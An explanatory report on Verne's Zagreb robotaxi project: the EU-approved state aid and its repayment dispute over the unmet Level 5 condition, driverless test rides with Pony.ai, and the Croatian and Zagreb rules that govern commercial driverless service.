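Under a condition set by the Commission, the company must pay Croatia 60% of any earnings above those forecast in its business plan. It keeps the other 40% so that it still has a reason to exceed the plan. Earnings are measured as EBITDA, which is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization.

Suppose the business plan shows earnings of €50 million and the company earns €80 million. It pays Croatia €18 million of the €30 million difference and keeps the other €12 million. If it earns €50 million or less, it pays nothing.

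Repayment is also capped at the aid the company actually received, adjusted for interest. If the company beat the plan by €200 million, 60% of the excess would be €120 million, but with €89.7 million of aid paid, it would owe only that amount plus the interest adjustment.

The repayment clause was meant mainly to apply if the service succeeded in other cities. The business plan included no income from outside Zagreb, although the EU Urban Mobility Observatory's *European Commission approves €179.5 million state aid to robo-taxi project* (2023) reported that the service would expand to other European cities if the trial succeeded. Without the clause, Croatia would have paid for the research and the company would have kept all the profit from abroad.

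The profit clause, which applies if Verne earns more than it planned, is separate from the repayment under discussion in 2026. That dispute is about whether Verne did the agreed work and can document its costs, so the company could owe money without ever making a profit. If Verne returns the whole grant, the profit clause will presumably no longer apply, because no aid will be left to repay.

### €897 million for Croatia, €89.7 million for the company

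In December 2025, headlines mentioned the robotaxi project alongside a much larger sum, the eighth instalment of Croatia's EU recovery money, worth about €897 million. Croatia has to show that it has met a set of targets before the EU pays each instalment. The eighth had 17 targets, one of which was the production and testing of Verne's 60 verification prototypes.

The EU instalment and the company's advance are separate payments. The EU pays the instalment to the Croatian state, which uses it for the whole plan, including railways, water supply and flood protection. The Croatian state paid the company its advance of €89.7 million in July 2023, long before the prototypes were ready. The instalment is almost exactly ten times the advance, so it is easy to confuse the two figures by misplacing a decimal point.

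Mate Rimac's company had met one of the conditions for the €897 million, and ministries and other bodies were responsible for the rest, although Simmonds opened her report by saying that Rimac had met "all of the necessary conditions". A country that misses a target doesn't necessarily lose the whole instalment, because the Commission can withhold just part of it.

The government still had a strong interest in the prototypes passing their checks. By the time of this instalment, Croatia had met only 62% of the targets in its plan, according to Diplomacy & Commerce, and had to meet the rest by August 2026. This may be one reason the deadline for the prototypes moved twice.

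Croatia Week reported that the Commission had approved the payment and accepted that the company had built and tested all 60 prototypes. The Commission also confirmed tests of autonomous driving systems, but the company or its partners probably ran these, since the Croatian Vehicle Centre had not tested the driving system. The approval established that Croatia had met its target, but left open whether the company had met the conditions of its own grant, which required much more than 60 prototypes.

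### Five more months

The grant project was originally due to end on 31 March 2026. On 8 April, the day the paid service opened, Glas Slavonije reported that the authorities had postponed the end date to 30 August at Verne's request. A further extension was hardly possible because Croatia had to complete everything in its recovery plan by 31 August.

Two days after the project ended, Verne listed the targets that the authorities had yet to assess, according to Glas Slavonije:

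- 50,000 free vouchers for people with disabilities, for rides in fully autonomous vehicles
- the production of fully autonomous electric cars adapted to passengers with disabilities
- working specialised infrastructure

Verne did not write that it had missed these targets, and SAFU had not yet ruled on whether it had. But the company could hardly have met the second target, since its two-seater was still in development.

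People could not have used most of the vouchers for the rides they were meant for, although the vouchers look like the easiest of the three to provide. The company was to distribute them in agreement with the City of Zagreb and the public transport operator, and the Commission's project page also lists people who have difficulty using other public transport as recipients. At the introductory fare of €1.99, 50,000 rides would have been worth just under €100,000, a tiny fraction of the grant. But Verne's whole service had provided only about 5,000 rides by mid-October 2026. At that pace, 50,000 rides would take about five years, even if every ride went to a voucher holder. Paid rides also still had an operator on board.

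In July 2026 Croatia requested changes to 34 measures in its EU recovery plan. It could have asked for easier targets for the robotaxi project, but the project isn't among the measures listed in the European Commission's *Prijedlog provedbene odluke Vijeća o izmjeni Provedbene odluke od 28. srpnja 2021* (2026), which proposed that EU governments accept the changes. Croatia even dropped a scheme to subsidise alternative-fuel vehicles for lack of demand. It may still have expected Verne to finish on time, or it may have decided that the remaining targets were not worth another negotiation.

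### Level 4 or Level 5

Verne's list left out the most difficult condition, which was to produce a kind of car that did not exist. According to Simmonds, the contract gave the company until the start of 2026 to produce a fully autonomous electric car at "the fifth level of autonomy", and 50 to 100 of them were to be in Zagreb.

On 28 August 2026, three days before the EU's deadline, the investigative site Index istrage reported that the company had not met the grant's main condition, which was to produce a Level 5 vehicle. Several unnamed sources in the report confirmed that the problem had come up in recent contacts between the company and the state, and said Rimac had no proof that he had produced such a vehicle. Vecernji.ba's *Propao projekt robotaksija* repeated the report.

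The sources are anonymous, but public information about the car supports their account. Mobileye Drive, the system Verne chose for the two-seater, is Level 4, so by February 2024 the company was planning to put a Level 4 system into a car that was supposed to reach Level 5.

Verne's best defence is that officials often used looser language. The Commission described the vehicle as "fully autonomous" in its press release and on its project page without giving a level, and Verne used the same phrase when it listed its results in September 2026. Many people would call a taxi with nobody at the wheel fully autonomous, even if it could not leave Zagreb. Research can also fail, and a company that has honestly tried to build something new and fallen short has not necessarily wasted the money. The Commission approved the grant knowing that this project carried high technological risks.

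This defence is weaker than it looks, because the case for the grant relied partly on Level 5. The Commission cited it when ruling out a less ambitious project, and Croatia used it to explain why nobody could compare the project's expected returns with those of others in the industry. A Level 4 car would have had obvious rivals, including Waymo's, and the Commission could have asked why Croatia needed to pay for another one.

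Croatia's transport ministry proposed a Level 5 car in March 2021, and the company accepted €89.7 million on that basis. Both could have known by then that the technology might not arrive in time, though it is still odd to hold a company to a condition that no carmaker in the world can meet. If the company later concluded that Level 4 was the realistic goal, it would have been sensible to ask for a change to the contract, but there is no public sign that it did.

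The rides without an operator began in September 2026, after the grant project had ended. They were on one fixed route, in a Chinese car that the grant had not paid for, so they don't settle the question of repayment in Verne's favour.

### What SAFU can decide

SAFU said on 31 August 2026 that it can terminate the contract, in which case the company has to return the money it received. Depending on the circumstances, SAFU can instead impose a financial correction, which reduces the grant without cancelling it.

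Separately from both, the company must return any part of the advance that it hasn't justified with accepted costs, even if SAFU finds nothing wrong with the results. SAFU said the company would not automatically have to repay the full €89.7 million, because the amount depended on what the company had achieved and which costs the grant could cover. The company had 30 days from the end of the project to submit its final claim, and it could use that time to justify more of the advance.

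The next day, Verne's management said it was ready to return the €89.7 million if the assessment showed that the company had not fully met its obligations. It also promised to make the result public.

The finance minister, Tomislav Ćorić, told reporters that he did not know the details, but that the idea behind Rimac's project was "worthy of every possible praise", IntelliNews reported. He was unsure whether Croatia could spend any returned money on something else, because the deadline for the recovery plan had just passed. Even a full repayment may therefore come too late to pay for another project under the plan.

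### The final claim

Verne submitted its final claim on 29 September, the last permitted day. The news site Index reported that the company was not seeking recognition of the remaining part of the advance. Asked by the news agency Hina, SAFU confirmed that the claim "does not include claimed costs", according to tportal's *SAFU potvrdio ključan detalj o Rimčevim robotaksijima* (2026).

That afternoon HRT reported that Verne would return all the money, citing SAFU's reading of the claim. Less than three hours later, tportal reported more cautiously that SAFU had only just received the documents and would determine the sum after reviewing them. Poslovni dnevnik's *Verne predao završni zahtjev bez novih troškova* reported the same the next morning.

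The two versions differ less than they seem to. SAFU had accepted costs that justified €8.77 million of the advance, and the company must return whatever it has not justified. If the company submitted no other costs, it owes at least €80.9 million, and SAFU's assessment of the results would determine only whether it must also return the €8.77 million. The minimum could be lower if SAFU was still checking earlier claims at the end of August, but HRT's report was probably roughly correct.

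Verne does not seem to have explained why it claimed nothing. It must have had bills from three years of work on the two-seater, and it could have kept the advance if SAFU had accepted about €175 million in costs. One guess is that SAFU had already made clear it would not accept the bills. Another is that the company wanted to avoid an argument about Level 5, since any costs it claimed would have been for a car that was supposed to reach that level.

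On 13 October, two weeks later, Pejković still described the outcome as open. He told Mrazović that Verne had completed a large part of its goals and that SAFU was now assessing the work, after which it would become clear "whether any funds need to be returned". He repeated that the company was ready to return the whole sum if necessary. His willingness to repay is to his credit, but the rest of his answer is hard to reconcile with Verne's own final claim. That claim included no costs, so he must have known that the open question was how much Verne would have to return.

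SAFU does not appear to have announced a decision since then. In early December 2026, neither the final sum nor a repayment date was public.

Returning the money would put a heavy strain on Verne's finances. The €89.7 million equals about 60% of all private investment in Verne by October, and the company has presumably spent much of that investment already. Pejković said the next funding round would pay for expansion into other cities, but unless Verne has kept the advance in reserve, some of the new money may have to go to the Croatian state.

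If Verne repaid the advance in full but without interest, it would still have gained from the grant at the state's expense. Vecernji.ba described the grant as practically an interest-free loan for a private project. That would be fair in this case, except that Vecernji.ba applied it to the whole €179.5 million and Croatia paid only half. By September 2026 Verne had held the advance for more than three years. Its own business plan put its cost of capital at 10 to 15% a year, so the use of the money was worth roughly €30 to 50 million.

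## The promise of rides without an operator in 2027

Verne began its driverless tests on 10 September 2026, while the authorities were still waiting for its final grant claim. A month later it promised that everyone in Zagreb would be able to use a driverless taxi in 2027. Keeping that promise is harder than the April launch, because Verne needs a driving system that can drive without an operator and a city rule that does not exist yet.

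### The tests that began in September

Only invited passengers can take the test rides, which run between Verne's headquarters in Buzin and the airport, according to the companies' release *Pony.ai and Verne Kick Off Fully Driverless Robotaxi Test Rides in Zagreb* (2026). Verne's staff watch the car remotely, as the Serbian broadcaster B92 reported in *Taksiji bez vozača od danas na ulicama Zagreba* (2026).

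The companies say the route is 22 kilometres long, but this probably counts both directions. Pavić wrote in Novi list's *Vozili smo se zagrebačkim robotaksijem* (2026) that his ride to the airport in October took about 17 minutes. To cover 22 kilometres in that time, the car would have had to average about 78 kilometres an hour, with traffic lights on the way and a top speed of 80.

Between April and the start of the tests, Verne's fleet drove more than 200,000 kilometres and completed several thousand customer rides. Even if it completed 5,000, the cars drove an average of 40 kilometres per ride. A trip from the city centre to the airport is less than half as long, so most of the driving must have been for other purposes, such as testing, mapping and reaching the next customer. The cars also had operators on board, and Verne does not seem to have published how often the operators intervened.

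Pony.ai's record in China is probably better evidence. Its cars have covered more than 40 million kilometres without an operator, and it runs paid driverless services in four large cities there. That much driving should have exposed many faults in the sensors and computers, but it is less useful for judging how the system handles Croatian drivers. *Pogledajte kako izgleda vožnja zagrebačkim ulicama u Verne taksiju bez vozača* (Vitas, 2026) quotes Pejković as saying that adapting the system to Croatia had taken some time, but that "now everything is done".

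In September, the companies still planned to extend the driverless routes over the following months to cover the whole service area. They may have finished the work for the road to the airport, but they had work left in the rest of Zagreb.

### A rainy ride to the airport

In October Verne took journalists along the same route. Uber's chief executive had tried the driverless car shortly before and was delighted with it, according to Poslovni dnevnik's *Prvi čovjek Ubera oduševljen vožnjom robotaksijem bez vozača u Zagrebu* (2026), though Uber is one of Verne's investors.

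The car was the same Chinese SUV that Verne uses for its paid rides. It still had its steering wheel and pedals, but Verne had removed the front passenger seat. Mrazović reported that the car sets off only when all the doors are shut and the passengers have fastened their seat belts, and that it chooses its route according to the weather, road conditions and closures. It has a direct link to Verne's operations centre for anything unexpected.

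The car can reach 130 kilometres an hour, but for now it drives no faster than 80. It therefore avoids the Zagreb bypass, a motorway, and takes the ordinary road towards Velika Gorica, passing the old terminal on the way to the airport.

The journalists were impressed. Mrazović called the ride flawless and noticed no sudden braking. Vitas was glad to see how the car drove in that morning's rain, and he found nothing to criticise either. Novi list reported that some drivers honked at the car for obeying the traffic rules, but more stared at the empty driver's seat and then smiled.

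These reports are good evidence that the car can make this trip in rain and ordinary traffic with nobody at the wheel. Verne could show much less in June 2024, when its car did not move.

Journalists' test rides provide very little evidence about rare mistakes, which matter most once the operator is gone. Suppose the car did something dangerous on one ride in 1,000. Ten journalists taking one ride each would still have a 99% chance of noticing nothing wrong. But 30 such cars giving 20 rides a day each would do something dangerous about four times a week. tportal's *Isprobali smo Verneov robotaksi* (2026) mentions in its headline a cyclist who appeared out of nowhere, but even a perfect reaction to one cyclist is only one observation.

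Verne also chose the route, which leaves out much of what makes Zagreb difficult to drive in. The system's map includes the city's tram tracks, but the trams do not run as far as Buzin or the airport. The car did not have to share a narrow street in the centre with a tram or join fast traffic on the bypass. A much better test would be several months of rides across the whole service area, with a published count of how often the car stopped or needed help.

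### The promise in full

Verne described its plan to the journalists in stages:

| Stage | Area | Passengers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | One route, from Buzin to the airport | Invited guests | Since September 2026 |
| Internal service | More than 100 km of routes across Zagreb | Verne's employees | Not given |
| Public service | Zagreb | Everyone | 2027 |
| Expansion | Other European cities, not named | Not given | After Zagreb |

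Pejković told Vitas that the public service would be commercial. The launch announcement in April, carried by AI Online (2026), had given no year for driverless rides and made them conditional on approvals and safety standards. Those conditions still apply, but Mrazović reported the new date without them. In 2021, Verne similarly did not mention how much its first date depended on public money.

It is also unclear how much of the city the driverless cars will cover. Verne's service area was about 90 square kilometres in April, and a city usually has at least 10 kilometres of streets per square kilometre, so more than 100 kilometres of routes would include roughly a tenth of the streets. That is plenty for employees who are testing the cars, but paying customers can already choose where a ride starts and ends within the service area. Verne could open a driverless service limited to those routes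 in December 2027 and say that it had kept its promise, even though the service would offer customers less than they have now.

The planned fleet is small too. The press had expected about 100 robotaxis on Zagreb's roads in 2026, but Verne now plans 30 for 2027. That may not be an increase, because Pejković said in October that the company already had 30 cars in the city. In July, *Служба незвичайних таксі почала працювати у столиці Хорватії* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian newspaper Закон і Бізнес, reported a plan for several dozen by the end of 2026. Verne therefore seems to intend to remove the operators from roughly its current fleet before buying many more cars. This makes sense, since each extra car with an operator adds to the company's losses.

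If each car gave 20 rides a day, 30 cars would provide 600, about 22 times Verne's daily average of about 27 in its first six months. Zagreb has more than 750,000 people, so most residents would still rarely see one of the cars.

### EU approval of the car

A carmaker must apply for and receive approval from a national authority before it can sell a new type of car in the EU. Since 2022, the EU rules for this approval have also covered the driving systems of fully automated cars, which need no supervision by a driver. Verne deals with the authorities in its partnership with Pony.ai and Uber, but it needs technical evidence from the companies that built the car and the driving system.

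Neither Verne nor Pony.ai seems to have announced EU approval of the Arcfox as a fully automated car. They might not need it for a fleet of 30, because the Croatian rules on vehicle approval also mention national certificates for individual vehicles, although it is uncertain whether Verne could use them for these cars. In September the companies said only that they had the approvals for testing with passengers on public roads, and a test permit does not allow a company to sell rides.

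### What Croatian law allows

Croatia changed two laws at the end of 2024. One of them, the Road Transport Act, now recognises automated passenger transport as a business. The parliamentary bill (Hrvatski sabor, 2024) defined it as public transport that a company registered in Croatia provides with fully automated vehicles. The new version of the act has applied since 5 December 2024, according to IUS-INFO's *Zakon o prijevozu u cestovnom prometu* (2024).

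The other law, on road traffic safety, sets the rules for the cars themselves. According to the government's final bill, *Konačni prijedlog zakona o izmjenama i dopunama Zakona o sigurnosti prometa* (Vlada Republike Hrvatske, 2024), a driverless car may drive only in an approved area and must carry a visible sign that it is fully automated. A company that sends one outside the area without permission risks a fine of €10,000 to €132,000.

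The bill also lets a supervisor in the operations centre approve a route that the driving system proposes, or choose another, for example when a robotaxi has stopped behind a lorry unloading in a narrow street. After an emergency stop, the supervisor can tell the car to move to a suitable place nearby at no more than six kilometres an hour. The supervisor never steers, and a driverless car has no operator at the wheel to brake when the system fails to notice a pedestrian, so the car has to avoid pedestrians by itself.

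Remote supervisors need a driving licence and a professional qualification, and they must be in Croatia while they work, so Pony.ai could not do the job from China. Verne does not seem to have said how many cars each supervisor will watch. If each watched only one, Verne would save little by removing the operators from its cars.

The owner of the car is normally responsible for its traffic offences. If a robotaxi runs a red light, Verne pays the fine that a driver would have paid, plus €230. The authorities can instead punish the maker of the driving system if it was at fault. The owner must also store data whenever someone intervenes, the car makes an emergency stop or an accident happens, keep it for at least 30 days and give it to the authorities on request. Croatia could therefore collect figures on interventions, which the public doesn't have.

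Another clause requires the Interior Ministry to ban a type of driverless car if one causes an incident that seriously endangers safety. The ban lasts until the owner or manufacturer has fixed the fault. The company can go to court but can't appeal against the ban. All of Verne's taxis are the same model with the same driving system, so one such incident could take the whole fleet off the road.

### The rule that Zagreb still has to change

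Croatian law lets cities decide where fully automated vehicles may drive, with the Interior Ministry's prior agreement. Zagreb had not made that decision when Verne opened its paid service in April 2026. Verne could probably open anyway because a licensed operator sat at the wheel, which made the car legally much like any other taxi.

In late November the city explained that the Road Transport Act requires it to approve paid driverless transport, and that it must first regulate how the vehicles may use its streets, according to Večernji.hr's *Stižu nova pravila za robotaksije u Zagrebu!*. The city now proposes to regulate that use by adding one point and one article to its general traffic decision. Its separate taxi rules stay the same.

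Antunović (2026), in *Tomašević priprema grad za Rimčeve robotaksije, otvara im gotovo sve ulice!*, reported on 3 December that the amendment was a precondition for paid rides without an operator. The proposed text would allow fully automated vehicles on all public roads where motor vehicles may drive. tportal's *Zagreb mijenja pravila za Rimčeve robotaksije* (2026) added that the proposal does not restrict them to certain streets, corridors or districts. It sets no maximum number of cars or start date, and it applies to every transport company.

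A broad rule like this has advantages. The city doesn't have to update a list of streets every time Verne adds a district, and Pony.ai knows better than the city where its system works. But the city gives up a simple way to keep the cars out of crowded streets until they have been shown to work elsewhere, though it could still set conditions when it decides whether to approve the service. The rule would also help Verne's rivals, such as Bolt, which has already agreed to work with Pony.ai in Europe and could apply in Zagreb too.

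### Who votes, and when

The City Assembly has to adopt the amendment. An earlier change to the same traffic decision indicates how long this could take. The city consulted the public online from 12 July to 11 August 2024, according to a City of Zagreb report. Grad Zagreb's draft *Odluka o izmjenama i dopunama Odluke o uređenju prometa* (2024) also required the consent of the Interior Ministry and the Ministry of Culture and Media before the Assembly's vote.

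No date for the new vote could be found as of early December 2026. If the city consults the public for a month again, the Assembly will probably not vote before early 2027. A service could still start that year, but after the vote the city would have to approve the service itself. The Assembly may also change the text, as it did in 2022 with the tender for the meadow near the Adriatic Bridge.

### Objections

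There are no known published objections to the December proposal from taxi drivers, councillors or safety experts. The proposal was only days old, so this does not mean they agree with it. Taxi drivers may also see little threat in 30 cars, compared with the 700 in the 2021 plan.

Members of parliament raised doubts about the national law in 2024. Sabina Glasovac, speaking for the Social Democrats, asked who would face criminal charges in cases involving a driverless car, and whether the government was preparing laws on insurance. Several others asked who would be liable if such a car injured or killed someone. Ivan Račan asked how the law would prevent misuse of the data the cars collect.

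The Croatian government replied that a new insurance law already covered compensation, and that EU rules and existing data protection law covered the data. On criminal charges, it pointed out that only companies could own the cars and that Croatia already had a law on corporate criminal liability. The reply settles who pays, which is probably what most victims will need to know first. It is less satisfying after a death, because a court can imprison a careless driver but can only fine a company or close it down.

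### What Verne can do itself

Verne can buy the cars, train the remote supervisors, map the streets and run the service for its employees. It also decides when to remove the operators where the law allows it, and a company that has missed several dates may feel pressure to do this too early. By early December there was no public sign that the employee service had begun. Its start would be the best early indication of whether 2027 is realistic, since Verne doesn't need paying customers for it.

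The driving system belongs to Pony.ai, so Verne can report faults but has to rely on its partner to fix them. Verne can apply to the city and argue its case, but it has even less control over when the Assembly votes and whether the Interior Ministry consents. It would have been more accurate for Verne to promise that it would be ready in 2027 if the city and the ministry agreed.

### Other cities

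Verne did not tell Mrazović which other European cities already had tests under way, or whether the test cars there had operators. In April it was still discussing permits with 11 cities.

EU approval of the car would help in other member states, but Verne would also have to comply with each country's traffic law and often meet city requirements. The UK has its own rules for approving vehicles. Verne once planned to start in Germany and the UK in 2027, which would mean meeting the requirements of two more countries in the same year it removes the operators in Zagreb. That seems unlikely for a company with about 30 cars, and the expansion also depends on the funding round that Pejković has announced.

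Verne's partners Pony.ai and Uber intend to put more than 2,000 robotaxis on European roads, according to their September announcement, *Pony.ai and Verne Kick Off Fully Driverless Robotaxi Test Rides in Zagreb*. Verne may run some of them, but Pony.ai also said that its mix of partners could vary by market, so it can expand with Uber in European cities where Verne never opens.
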